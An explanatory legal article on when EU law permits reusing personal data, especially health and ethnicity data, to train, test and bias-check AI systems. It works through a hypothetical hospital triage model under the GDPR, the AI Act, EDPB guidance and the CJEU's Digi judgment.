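# Reusing personal data to build and test safety-critical AI under public-interest exemptions

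## What is reuse of personal data, and why does the law restrict it?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often train and test their systems on information that people handed over for some other reason, such as hospital records, police files or messages to a customer-service desk. When the information is about identifiable living people, European law treats it as personal data and restricts its reuse. The main law is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016). It allows reuse on certain conditions, some of which are easier to meet when the new use benefits the public, as medical research does. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets rules for AI systems themselves.

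### An invented example: the hospital's triage model

A hypothetical hospital group runs several emergency departments and records the symptoms, blood pressure, test results and final diagnosis from every visit. Nurses and doctors collected this information to treat each patient. The group now wants to use the records to train a triage model, which is software that estimates how urgently each new arrival needs a doctor. It then wants to check whether the model misses serious illness more often in patients from an ethnic minority.

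Suppose the model wrongly rates 80 of 1,000 seriously ill majority patients as able to wait, and 9 of 50 seriously ill minority patients. The miss rates are 8% and 18%. Without data on ethnicity, the hospital would see only the combined rate of about 8.5% (89 of 1,050) and could not detect the difference. With only 50 minority patients in the sample, the true miss rate for that group could plausibly lie anywhere between about 10% and 31%, so the hospital would want more minority patients' records before drawing a conclusion. Protecting a group through such checks therefore tends to require more sensitive data about its members.

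Nearly everything in the records is personal data. Replacing names with code numbers does not change this, because the hospital can reverse the codes. Under the GDPR, such data is "pseudonymised" and still covered. Only anonymised data, from which nobody can reasonably identify a person, falls outside the law. Detailed emergency records are hard to anonymise because a rare injury, a date and a home district may be enough to identify someone.

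Much of the material also belongs to what the GDPR calls special categories of personal data, or sensitive data. These are data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data, and biometric data used to identify a person. The hospital's project uses health data throughout, and its bias check also uses data on ethnicity.

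The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here the controller is the hospital group. If it hires a software company that only follows its instructions, the company is a processor, with fewer duties. A company that uses the records to improve its own product becomes a controller too. In AI projects, the boundary between controller and processor is often unclear. In its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, advises organisations assembling a training dataset to decide case by case who is a controller. The guidelines are still a consultation draft and concern data that companies collect from the internet, but a hospital and its supplier face the same question.

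### Why the original purpose matters

The central rule is purpose limitation. Article 5 of the GDPR, reprinted in *Chapter II* by Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), requires a controller to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars further processing that is incompatible with those purposes. "Further processing" is the legal term for reuse. The rule has constitutional weight because Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data as a right of its own and requires organisations to process such data fairly and for specified purposes.

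The hospital example shows why legislators restricted reuse. A patient with chest pain answers questions about drug use or pregnancy because the nurse needs to know, and cannot realistically bargain over what happens to the answers later. If the hospital could use those answers however it liked, some patients would have reason to hold back, which would make their care worse. Patients also cannot object to a use they know nothing about. Leaks or misuse of data about health or ethnicity can do serious harm, since employers, insurers or officials could use the data to discriminate.

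None of these reasons is an argument against every reuse. A triage model that catches more cases of sepsis would help future patients, probably including many of the people whose records were used. The GDPR therefore requires the controller to justify the reuse on several separate points.

### The checks that reuse must pass

The hospital first needs a permitted purpose, which it can get in three ways. It can ask the patients for new consent. It can rely on an EU or national law that provides for the reuse, if that law is a necessary and proportionate measure for certain public objectives. Or it can show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one under Article 6(4), which considers factors such as the link between the two purposes. Reuse for scientific research counts as compatible if the controller has proper safeguards in place.

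Article 6(1) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, so the hospital needs one even if its purpose is permitted. The six bases are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. A private hospital might rely on legitimate interests. According to the EDPB, the controller must then meet three conditions: the interest is legitimate, the processing is necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so a public hospital would more likely rely on the public-task basis.

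Lawyers disagree about how separate these two points are. Recital 50, a passage in the GDPR's preamble, suggests that a controller whose new purpose is compatible needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed the collection. Even on that reading, some legal basis must exist, and a controller that did not collect the data itself, such as an outside software company, can hardly rely on the original collector's.

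Article 9(1) of the GDPR also prohibits the use of sensitive data unless one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2) applies. The hospital recorded its patients' symptoms under the exception for diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services, which is open only to people who have a duty of professional secrecy or work under someone who does. Whether building software counts as managing a health service is debatable. The hospital could instead ask for explicit consent, but it would have to reach many thousands of former patients. Some would refuse, and those who agreed could withdraw at any time.

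That leaves the grounds that rest on a benefit to the public. Four of them matter most for AI:

- Article 6(1)(e), a legal basis: processing that is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority.
- Article 9(2)(g), an exception for sensitive data: reasons of "substantial public interest".
- Article 9(2)(i), an exception for sensitive data: public interest in public health, which expressly includes high standards of quality and safety in health care and medical devices.
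- Article 9(2)(j), an exception for sensitive data: archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics.

A controller can invoke any of the four only if an EU or national law supports it. For the public-task basis, that law must pursue an objective of public interest in a proportionate way. It need not mention AI, as long as the processing is necessary for a task the law gives the controller. The exceptions for sensitive data also require the law to contain specific safeguards for the people concerned. Member states may add further conditions for genetic, biometric and health data under Article 9(4). The same triage project may therefore have clear legal support in a country that has passed a suitable health-research law and none in a neighbouring country.

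Passing one check does not make up for failing another. If the hospital persuaded its regulator that triage research was compatible with care but could find no exception for health data, it could not lawfully train the model on the records. Even when a reuse passes every check, the GDPR's general duties still apply, including data minimisation, which limits the controller to the data it needs for the purpose.

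### Training, validating, testing and monitoring

"Using data to build AI" covers several activities, which the AI Act defines separately. The definitions below come from *Article 3* in an online edition of the Act maintained by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

Developers use training data to fit the model's parameters, the internal numbers it adjusts as it processes examples. The hospital would use most of its past records for this. Validation data help developers evaluate the trained model and tune the settings it does not learn for itself, such as how long training runs. Testing data provide an independent evaluation of the system before it goes on the market or into use. The hospital would hold back some records for this, because a model can score well on patients whose records it has already processed and still fail on new ones. In post-market monitoring, the organisation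 that supplied the system collects and reviews experience of its use after launch to find out whether anything needs correcting.

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so it applies to the hospital's training run from the moment somebody opens the records. The AI Act still affects development, because a high-risk system must meet the Act's data standards when it enters service, and by then its makers have already chosen the data. For high-risk systems that do not learn from data, such as a triage tool that runs on hand-written rules, those standards apply only to the testing data.

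Monitoring the triage model is also difficult because, once in use, it affects the records the hospital uses to judge it. A patient whom the model rates as able to wait may give up and go home, and the hospital may never learn that the patient was seriously ill. The file will then make the model's prediction look correct. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look out for this kind of bias, in which a system's outputs shape its later inputs.

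The GDPR contains no separate rules for training and testing. A controller has to state the purpose of each use and show that it needs the data for that purpose. The hospital may not need patients' ethnicity to train the model, for example, but it can hardly compare miss rates between ethnic groups without it. Permission for one stage therefore does not by itself cover the rest of the project.

### What the AI Act means by "high-risk" and "safety component"

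Engineers use "safety-critical" for systems whose failure can kill or injure. The AI Act's main category, "high-risk", is broader because it also includes systems that threaten people's rights. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* lists tools for screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness, assessing asylum claims and dispatching ambulances. It also lists emergency patient triage, so the hospital's model would be high-risk.

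An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product rules, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* that the European Commission's draft guidance leaves room for triage systems to count as medical devices, which could make them high-risk in this way. The maker would then have to comply with both the medical device rules and the AI Act, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission offers draft guidance on risk classification for medtech, biometrics, triage* (2026). The high-risk duties apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, but to systems in regulated products only from 2 August 2028.

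The AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, narrowed the definition of "safety component". The term still means a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. But a part now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to concern that the old wording would cover systems that posed little danger.

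The new text excludes AI that serves only purposes such as convenience, efficiency or user assistance from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An app that helps patients find the right waiting room would probably fall outside the definition, but software that sets the dose in an infusion pump falls within it, even if its maker says the purpose is efficiency. Providers have some discretion because they determine the intended purpose, but the failure test limits how far they can avoid the definition by careful labelling.

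These classifications decide which duties and permissions apply, so a developer cannot get access to data just by describing a project as safety work. The AI Act's permissions are even less available for some clearly safety-critical products, such as cars, than for hospitals. The EU puts the AI requirements for cars in the sector's own legislation, and under Article 2(2) most of the AI Act does not apply to high-risk systems in that group.

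### Where the two laws pull apart

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to use suitable data. The provider is the body that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Our hospital group would be a provider if it built the triage model for its own wards, and it would also be a deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system. *Article 10*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, requires the training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and take measures against any it finds.

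All of this gives a provider reason to use more data, and more detailed data. But the GDPR requires it to use no more than it needs, and prohibits the use of ethnicity and health data unless an exception applies. In the hospital's case, the conflict is sharpest over the 50 minority patients. Fair testing requires more of their records, with ethnicity attached, while data protection law gives that information its strongest protection.

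The AI Act and the GDPR conflict partly because they have different purposes. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the AI Act as product safety regulation that includes a concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right. The conflict is easy to overstate, though, because Article 10 of the AI Act requires an examination for bias without prescribing the use of sensitive data, and in some cases a provider can use other information instead. Article 10 also requires the provider to keep track of where its data came from and, for personal data, the purpose for which they were first collected. A provider that follows it properly will therefore face the purpose-limitation question before it has built anything.

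### Which law comes first

Article 2(7) of the AI Act sets out how the Act relates to EU data protection law. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* prints the version in force since July 2026 beside the old one. The current version confirms that EU law on personal data and privacy applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act. It then provides that the Act does not affect the GDPR, "without prejudice to" Articles 4a and 59 of the Act. The earlier version referred to Article 10(5) instead of Article 4a, but the AI Omnibus deleted that paragraph and moved a wider version of it to Article 4a.

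So the GDPR applies in full unless one of the two named articles provides otherwise. A provider cannot treat the duty to use representative data as permission to collect that data. If the hospital could make its dataset representative only by breaching the GDPR, it would have to find another way or keep the model out of service.

Article 4a, the bias-detection rule, allows limited use of sensitive data to find and correct bias. The legislators declared this work a substantial public interest in recital 9 of the amending regulation and tied the rule to Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. That GDPR exception requires a supporting law. Article 4a is such a law, so the hospital no longer depends on its national parliament having passed one. The rule already applies, ahead of the high-risk duties, so that providers can prepare. Its conditions apply in addition to the GDPR's. The natural reading is that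 Article 4a lifts the ban on using sensitive data, but the hospital must still establish its purpose and legal basis in the usual way.

Article 59 lets certain public-interest projects reuse personal data in a sandbox, a programme in which a regulator supervises development for a limited time. The GDPR still applies. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, developers in a sandbox still need a legal basis, and member states may differ over whether those developers can rely on substantial public interest.

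How the AI Act and the GDPR fit together in practice is still partly unsettled. *Algorithmic discrimination under the AI Act and the GDPR* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025) found that the GDPR appears to restrict bias work more than the AI Act does, and suggested that legislators or regulators might need to resolve the uncertainty. Article 4a has since resolved some of it. The Commission and the EDPB are also drafting joint guidelines, and the IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that a final version could come by the end of the year. The Data Omnibus, a proposal to amend the GDPR itself, was still before the EU's legislators on 3 December 2026, according to Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe*.

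As the law stands, the hospital has six main routes, and it may need to combine them:

| Route | Rule | What it can settle | What it would mean for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh consent | GDPR, Articles 6(1)(a) and 9(2)(a) | Purpose, legal basis and sensitive data | Asking former patients, who may refuse or withdraw |
| Compatible purpose | GDPR, Article 6(4) | Purpose | Showing that building the model is close enough to care; health data still need an exception |
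| Scientific research | GDPR, Articles 5(1)(b) and 9(2)(j) | Purpose, and sensitive data where a research law exists | Qualifying as research and putting safeguards in place |
| Public-interest law | GDPR, Articles 6(1)(e), 9(2)(g) and 9(2)(i) | All three, if the law provides for the reuse | Finding an EU or national law that covers the project |
| Bias detection | AI Act, Article 4a | Sensitive data | Using ethnicity to find and correct bias, and for nothing else |
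| Sandbox | AI Act, Article 59 | Purpose, inside the sandbox | Joining a supervised programme for a qualifying project |

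## When may data collected for one purpose be used to build or test AI?

Without a special exemption, an organisation that wants to reuse personal data for AI usually has to pass the compatibility test in Article 6(4) of the GDPR. The organisation, as controller, carries out the test itself and must be able to show a regulator how it reached its answer. Under recital 50, it must also have met every requirement for the original processing. For example, if a hospital group recorded data unlawfully, having a closely related new purpose does not make up for that.

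The test applies only when the purpose is new. The CNIL's *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), the French data protection authority's how-to sheet for AI developers, advises that a controller needs no test for a purpose, even a secondary one, that it planned and told people about when it collected the data. Suppose the hospital group tells every new patient from January that it will use their records to develop triage software. For those patients, development is one of the original purposes, and only the older records need the test. The notice would have to be specific, and a vague line about improving services would hardly be enough, because the GDPR requires explicit purposes.

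### The five factors

Article 6(4) lists five factors that the controller must take into account:

- The link between the old purpose and the new one. A shop that uses delivery addresses to plan its delivery routes stays close to the original purpose. If it uses them to train a credit-scoring model, it does not.
- The context of the collection, especially the relationship between the people and the controller. What matters here is what people could reasonably expect.
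- The nature of the data. Sensitive data and data on criminal convictions weigh against reuse, and the CNIL also mentions location data and data about children.
- The possible consequences for the people concerned.
- The safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The GDPR does not weight the factors, and its list is not exhaustive, so a controller may have to consider others too. Good safeguards can make up for some of the risk from the type of data or the consequences of reusing it. They do little to make up for a missing link between the original purpose and the new one. Replacing patients' names with codes, for example, does not connect an unrelated project to their care.

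### When consent or a law replaces the test

A controller can skip the test if people consent to the new purpose. LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2024), the data protection authority of a German state, considers consent unsuitable for most large training datasets because the developer often does not know who is in them. Consent is more realistic for an organisation in direct contact with its users. For example, Doctolib, a medical appointment service, asks for explicit consent before it trains AI models on users' health data, according to conference slides from DSRI (2025), a German foundation for law and computing. If a person withdraws consent, the controller must delete their data unless it has another legal ground for keeping the data. After training, deletion may be hard to do without damaging the system.

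The controller can also skip the test if an EU or national law provides for the reuse. Article 23(1) of the GDPR lists the public objectives that such a law may serve, including public security, the prosecution of crime and public health. A statute that orders hospitals to supply records for checking the safety of medical software could qualify.

A public body's general task may not be a sufficient legal basis for an AI project. LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2026) advises public administrations that large-scale processing, or AI that yields new and more intrusive insights, can require its own legal basis even if no sensitive data are involved. In the authority's view, a system always requires one if it builds personality profiles or compares data across separate administrative procedures.

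### The Digi judgment

The main ruling on the test is *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), usually shortened to *Digi*, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU interprets EU law at the request of national courts, which then decide the case.

After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a large Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a separate database to run tests and correct errors. It then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker, someone who looks for security holes to report them, gained access to Digi's data on about 322,000 people and sent the company a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the fault, deleted the copy and notified the Hungarian data protection authority. The authority fined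 Digi 100 million forints (about €248,000), finding that it had kept the data for nearly 18 months for no purpose.

Digi argued that the copy served the original purpose because it kept subscribers' data accessible while engineers corrected the errors. The authority saw testing as a separate purpose. The CJEU held that any processing after the initial collection is "further" processing, including a copy a company makes for itself. It also held that compatibility must be assessed only if the purposes differ. It told the Hungarian court to compare the testing and repair of the database with the original purpose of concluding and performing customer contracts.

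The comparison favoured Digi. The Court saw a specific link between the two purposes because errors in a subscriber database can disrupt the service that customers pay for. It also found that such testing did not depart from customers' legitimate expectations. Nothing in the file suggested that the data were sensitive, that the testing itself had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, though the Court left the Hungarian judges to verify this. More generally, it explained that the Article 6(4) factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes.

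Digi also had to comply with the principle of storage limitation when keeping the copy. Under that principle, a controller may keep identifiable data only as long as its purpose requires. The CJEU held that a controller therefore could not keep a test database longer than it needed to run the tests and correct errors, and that Digi's claim to have kept it by mistake was irrelevant.

According to Halász's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the Budapest court then accepted that making the copy was lawful but upheld the finding on late deletion, and the authority reduced the fine to 80 million forints. The court also suggested that meeting even one of the conditions in Article 6(4) may be enough. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's instruction to consider all five factors, and a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

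### From fixing a database to training a model

*Digi* did not involve AI, and its facts favoured the company, which was repairing the system that held its customers' data for the benefit of those same customers. The closest AI equivalent is a hospital that already uses a triage model, suspects a fault and runs recent records through the model to find the cause. A fault in the model could harm patients' care much as a database error could harm Digi's service.

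Training a new model is further from the original purpose of care. A patient treated for chest pain last year was treated without the model, which mainly benefits later patients. If every improvement to a service counted as part of the service, the compatibility test would exclude very little, so the Court's phrase "sufficiently close" has to mean something narrower. But the CJEU did not require the reuse to be indispensable to the original purpose, and it recognised that the factors leave controllers some flexibility. A hospital can fairly argue that a triage tool for its own emergency departments is closer to care than a model that predicts which patients will pay their bills late.

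The ruling on storage probably matters just as much to AI developers. They often want to keep datasets for later versions, and *Digi* allows this only while a real and lawful purpose continues. Deleting the dataset may not remove all the personal data, because a trained model can retain some of it. The judgment does not address this, since the problem does not arise with a test database.

The CJEU dealt with another software trial in *K GmbH* (C-65/23, December 2024), which the case-law index IPCuria lists under purpose limitation. A German employer had relied on an agreement with its works council to pass staff records to its parent company for a trial of new personnel software. The Court held that such an agreement must comply with the GDPR's general principles. An employer therefore cannot avoid those principles by negotiating permission for a test.

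### Does compatible reuse need its own legal basis?

If recital 50 is read literally, the hospital would only have to show compatibility, and its original legal basis would cover the training as well.

The objection is that Article 6(1) makes no exception for compatible reuse, and a recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it. The CNIL takes this side and advises controllers to always identify a valid legal basis, even for compatible reuse. LfDI Baden-Württemberg calls the question disputed.

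*Digi* resolves only part of the disagreement. The Court quoted the recital as part of the legal background, then held that any processing must satisfy one of the conditions in Article 6. Reuse therefore needs a legal basis, but the judgment leaves open whether the basis for the original collection can also cover the reuse.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft, treat compatibility and lawfulness as separate questions. A controller may often keep its original legal basis, such as a public task or legitimate interests, but must check that the basis suits the new use. Consent and legal obligations are less likely to carry over, because people consent to specific uses and a legal obligation covers only the processing it requires. The draft concerns research, but its reasoning seems to apply to other reuse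 too.

The dispute matters most when the controller originally relied on a contract. LfDI Baden-Württemberg gives the example of a customer who has a company build an AI speech generator from recordings of the customer's own voice. The contract covers that use, but not using the recordings to improve the company's underlying model, because that is at best useful for the contract, not necessary. A private hospital that treats patients under contract is in a similar position, and would do better to rely on legitimate interests for the training and document its reasons. It would then matter little which reading of recital 50 is right.

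For health data, the EDPB's draft also requires the controller to check that its original exception from the ban suits the reuse.

### When the data pass to another organisation

If the hospital group gives the records to a software company that will use them for its own product, the transfer is itself a reuse. According to the CNIL, the organisation that collected the data must run the compatibility test on the transfer, unless it told people about it when collecting their data. The context factor becomes harder to satisfy because patients have a relationship with the hospital but not with the company.

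The company needs its own legal basis and must respect people's rights, including the right to learn what it is doing. It must not use a dataset whose creation or sharing was manifestly unlawful, and doing so can be a criminal offence in France. The CNIL does not expect the company to audit everything, and it accepts that minor defects in a dataset need not prevent lawful reuse. It recommends a contract that records where the data came from, the legal basis for collecting them and what the people concerned were told.

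If the company wants to rely on consent that the hospital obtained, it must be able to prove that patients gave it. A contract clause in which the hospital promises to obtain valid consent is not proof.

### Telling people about the new purpose

Under Article 13(3) of the GDPR, a controller that collected data directly from people must tell them about a new purpose before the reuse begins. The only general exception is for people who already have the information. Article 14 places a similar duty on an organisation that obtained the data elsewhere, but exempts it if informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Oddly, a hospital must therefore inform its former patients, many of whom may have moved, while a software company that receives the same records may be exempt.

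Notice allows people to use their other rights. When the legal basis is legitimate interests or a public task, they can object to the reuse, but they can hardly do so if they have never heard of it. Notice can also affect the compatibility test, because it shapes what people expect. The DSRI slides point out that it does so only from the moment people receive it, so a letter sent this year is not evidence of what a patient expected three years ago.

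The GDPR does not expressly require controllers to tell people that an AI system will process their data. The DSK's *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), a resolution of the conference of German data protection authorities, proposes adding this duty.

### Where French and German advice differs

The CNIL treats the existing rules as workable, and its how-to sheet guides developers through compatibility, legal basis and notice. The GDPR presumes that reuse for scientific research or statistics is compatible with the original purpose. The CNIL does not accept that training a model qualifies as statistical processing merely because machine learning is a statistical technique. Training aims to obtain a model, while statistical processing under the GDPR aims only to produce aggregate figures. A developer that wants to turn an existing research dataset into a commercial product must also apply the ordinary compatibility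 test, unless the data are anonymous.

The German authorities see a larger gap in the law. In its resolution, the DSK called for new legal bases specific to AI, with clear conditions and outright prohibitions. One situation it named is the reuse of data, including sensitive data, to build internal models for a particular field, which describes the hospital's triage model almost exactly. The DSK did not claim that current law forbids such projects, but a German hospital has less reason than a French one to assume that a careful compatibility assessment will be enough.

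### Applying the factors to the hospital

Suppose the hospital group wants to use the triage model only in its own emergency departments, and its tests include comparing miss rates between ethnic groups.

| Factor | Training the model | Testing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Link with care | Indirect: the records help build a tool for later patients | Closer: the records help show whether the tool is safe on the hospital's own wards |
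| Context | Few patients would expect their files to shape software | Patients can more easily expect a hospital to check its tools |
| Nature of the data | Health data, usually without ethnicity | Health data, with ethnicity for the bias check |
| Consequences | The model may retain personal details, which could spread if the hospital shares it | The main result is a set of error rates, though small groups may be recognisable |
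| Safeguards | Coded records, restricted access and checks on what the model retains | A smaller coded set that stays in the hospital until the tests end |

Testing has the better case on the link, the context and the consequences, but not on the nature of the data, because of the ethnicity records. The hospital could reduce this problem by keeping ethnicity in a separate file and joining it to the test records only for the comparison. It should also be careful about publishing results for the 50 seriously ill minority patients, since a detailed breakdown of nine missed cases could identify someone.

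Training a model for the hospital's own wards is arguably allowed, but a regulator could reasonably disagree, particularly if the hospital has not told patients. The case would be much weaker if the group planned to sell the model, because the training would be less closely linked to its patients' care and any personal details in the model would spread further.

The answer can therefore differ between building and testing. A hospital that concludes it may not train a model on its old records could still buy one from a supplier and use a limited set of those records to test whether it is safe for its patients. The hospital would still need a legal basis and an exception for the health data. After the tests, it would have to delete its copy of the records unless it had a definite reason to keep them, such as a scheduled test of the model's next version.

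## When does AI development count as scientific research?

The hospital group could skip the compatibility test if its triage project counted as scientific research, because the GDPR presumes that research with proper safeguards is compatible with the original purpose. But the GDPR does not define scientific research. Recital 159 calls for a broad reading that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded work, which could cover much of what AI companies do.

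The most detailed official guidance is the EDPB's draft Guidelines 1/2026 of April 2026. The EDPB accepts the broad reading of "scientific research" but holds that the term cannot be stretched beyond its common meaning (EDPB, 2026). It took comments on the draft until 25 June and had not published a final version by early December.

### What the label changes

The presumption also covers transfers. If the hospital group gives records to a university for the university's own research, neither has to run the compatibility test. The presumption does not apply if a software company receives the same records to improve its product.

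A controller may also keep data for research after the original purpose has ended. Digi had to delete its test database once the tests were over, but a research team may keep a dataset to let others check its results or to use in later projects. The EDPB expects the controller to name at least the area of research and to show that the future work is reasonably foreseeable, so it is not enough that the records might be useful to science one day.

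Counting as research also limits people's rights over their data. A controller can refuse to erase someone's data if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Erasing one patient's data from a training set of several hundred thousand visits would hardly ever do that, but erasing a few patients' data from a test that depends on 50 seriously ill minority patients might. People can still object to research unless it is necessary for a task in the public interest. The EDPB reads this exception as covering some private controllers whose legitimate interest coincides with a public one. Article 89(2) of the GDPR also lets national law limit the rights of access, correction and objection if they would seriously impair the research.

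### What the label leaves in place

The hospital still needs a legal basis, although one is easier to find for research. The EDPB lists laws in Finland, France, Iceland, Italy and Sweden that can support research as a public task, and private organisations may rely on such a law if it covers them. Other private developers would probably rely on legitimate interests. The EDPB says that research, even commercial research, carries significant weight when the controller balances its interests against those of the people whose data it uses.

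That weight does not help a developer that does not need the data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, final since November, rule out this legal basis if a less intrusive method would reasonably work just as well. A developer that could get the same result from anonymised records therefore fails before any balancing.

Health data still need an exception under Article 9. If no EU or national research law provides one, the usual alternative is explicit consent, which can be broader for research than for other purposes. The EDPB gives the example of university hospitals that ask patients to make their treatment data available to a range of named medical disciplines. The consent covers data from five years of treatment, after which the hospitals ask again. An ethics committee must approve each project, and patients can follow the projects on a website or by newsletter.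 Our hospital could copy this for new patients, but it would not solve the problem of the old records.

Finally, Article 89 requires safeguards, in particular to keep the use of data to a minimum. According to the EDPB, researchers should use anonymised data if the project can succeed with them, pseudonymised data if it cannot, and directly identifying data only where this is strictly necessary and proportionate. Depending on the risk, they may also need ethical oversight, confidentiality agreements or a secure processing environment, which is a closed computer system where researchers can analyse records but not copy them.

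In one of the EDPB's examples, researchers study pupils' records remotely and can download only aggregated results. A trained model is not safely aggregated, because it may retain details of individual records. A hospital that lets a developer train a model in a secure environment should therefore test what the model has memorised before it leaves that environment.

### The six factors

The EDPB asks controllers to examine six factors:

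- **Method.** The team works systematically, normally with a research plan and a hypothesis. Exploratory work may have a stated objective instead.
- **Ethics.** The work follows the ethical standards of its field, including those on consent to take part, transparency and oversight.
- **Verifiability and transparency.** Others can criticise the methods, data and conclusions, normally through peer review. The team shares its results or will do so later, within limits such as trade secrets.
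- **Autonomy and independence.** The researchers choose their questions and methods and are free to publish. They have academic qualifications or proven experience, or work under someone who does.
- **Objectives.** The work aims to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing. It may have a commercial aim as well.
- **Contribution.** The work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

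A project that meets all six factors is presumed to be scientific research. If it misses any, the controller has to justify calling it that, which becomes easier the more factors the project meets. The EDPB does not make any single factor compulsory or give the factors weights. Its guidelines do not bind the courts, which could define scientific research differently.

In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up called GSPM AI wants to study bias in generative AI models. It forms a joint research group with a university faculty. The group submits its plans to the university's ethics board and wins funding from a foundation that supports only projects with established methods, ethical review and public results. The partners then publish a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB counts this as scientific research, although the company may use the results commercially. Outside institutions supply most of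 what the factors require here, so a company working alone would need substitutes for them.

At the other extreme, a retailer analyses online sales to learn which groups of customers buy what, and how often they come back. Its marketing staff do the work, nobody outside sees the results, and the only aim is better marketing. The EDPB finds that this is not scientific research. Most AI development falls between the start-up and the retailer.

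### Three AI projects compared

Suppose a software company supplies the triage model. In one project, the hospital group and a university measure how often the model misses serious illness in different ethnic groups, and publish the results. In another, the supplier runs the model on old hospital records to decide whether the model is ready for release, and does not publish the report. In a third, the supplier uses the records to train a new version for sale to other hospitals.

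| Factor | Published safety study | Unpublished evaluation before release | Training a product for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Strong: a plan written in advance | Often strong: fixed tests and pass marks | Systematic, but often with no research question |
| Ethics | Met through an ethics committee | Depends on whether the company arranges a review | Depends on whether the company arranges a review |
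| Verifiability | Strong: outsiders can check the work | Missing | Usually missing: only the product leaves the company |
| Autonomy | Met if the team may publish bad results | Weak: the release plan sets the question and the deadline | Weak: the product plan sets the goal |
| Objectives | Knowledge about errors in triage | The safety of one product | Mainly sales, though patients may benefit |
| Contribution | Likely | Small, unless the tests are new | Possible, if the technique is new |

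The published study has a good claim to the presumption, but a lack of autonomy is the factor most likely to undermine that claim. If the supplier could veto a paper that reported a high miss rate, the study would lose much of its independence and transparency.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to counting the pre-release evaluation as research. The company could strengthen its case by committing to publish the method and error rates after launch, since the EDPB accepts later sharing and allows for trade secrets. Without that commitment, the evaluation looks more like quality control. The draft gives research its privileges partly because others can check and use the findings, which they can't do with a confidential report, even though stopping the release of a dangerous model could protect more patients than a journal article. The company may still be able to reuse the records on another basis,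 such as the ordinary compatibility test.

A profit motive alone does not stop the third project from counting as scientific research. The EDPB accepts a drug company's clinical trial as research because qualified researchers run it under an ethically reviewed plan, publish the results and add to knowledge of a rare disease. Routine product training usually doesn't address a question that matters beyond the product. If the supplier developed and published a new way to train models on small patient groups, that part of the work might qualify, but retraining the model each year on newer records would not.

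If a company starts with research and then sells the result, the presumption does not cover the sale, which needs the ordinary compatibility test. The EDPB gives the example of an institute that collected social media posts to study a dialect and then used them to develop a spelling app. The institute needed no test because the app served another research project, on how people's writing improves, but selling the app would have been a different purpose.

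If a trained model contains no personal data, the supplier can probably treat it as a research result and use it commercially, as GSPM AI may. If the model has memorised patients' details, selling it means using their data again for a purpose that is no longer research.

### The definition proposed for the GDPR

The Commission's Data Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) reproduces the definition, which covers "any research which can also support innovation, such as technological development and demonstration". The research must add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways, aim to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It may also serve a commercial interest.

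These conditions match three of the EDPB's six factors: ethics, objectives and contribution. The proposed definition has no equivalent of method, verifiability or autonomy. The unpublished evaluation and the product training are weakest on verifiability and autonomy, so both would have a better chance under the Commission's wording. The supplier would still have to show that it aimed at general knowledge, which is hard to do for results it never intends to share.

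In the European Parliament, the two lead negotiators want opposite changes. Aura Salla follows the OECD's template for research and development. Marina Kaljurand would drop the sentence on commercial interests and limit research to autonomous work in the public interest. Some members want the text to confirm that developing, training, testing and validating AI can be research if it meets the general conditions. Others, on the far left and far right, would exclude AI development and training outright. Wyber, writing for a group that represents researchers, universities and libraries, favours a clear definition over leaving courts and regulators to decide each case. Those who would delete the definition worry that it could be used to weaken data protection.

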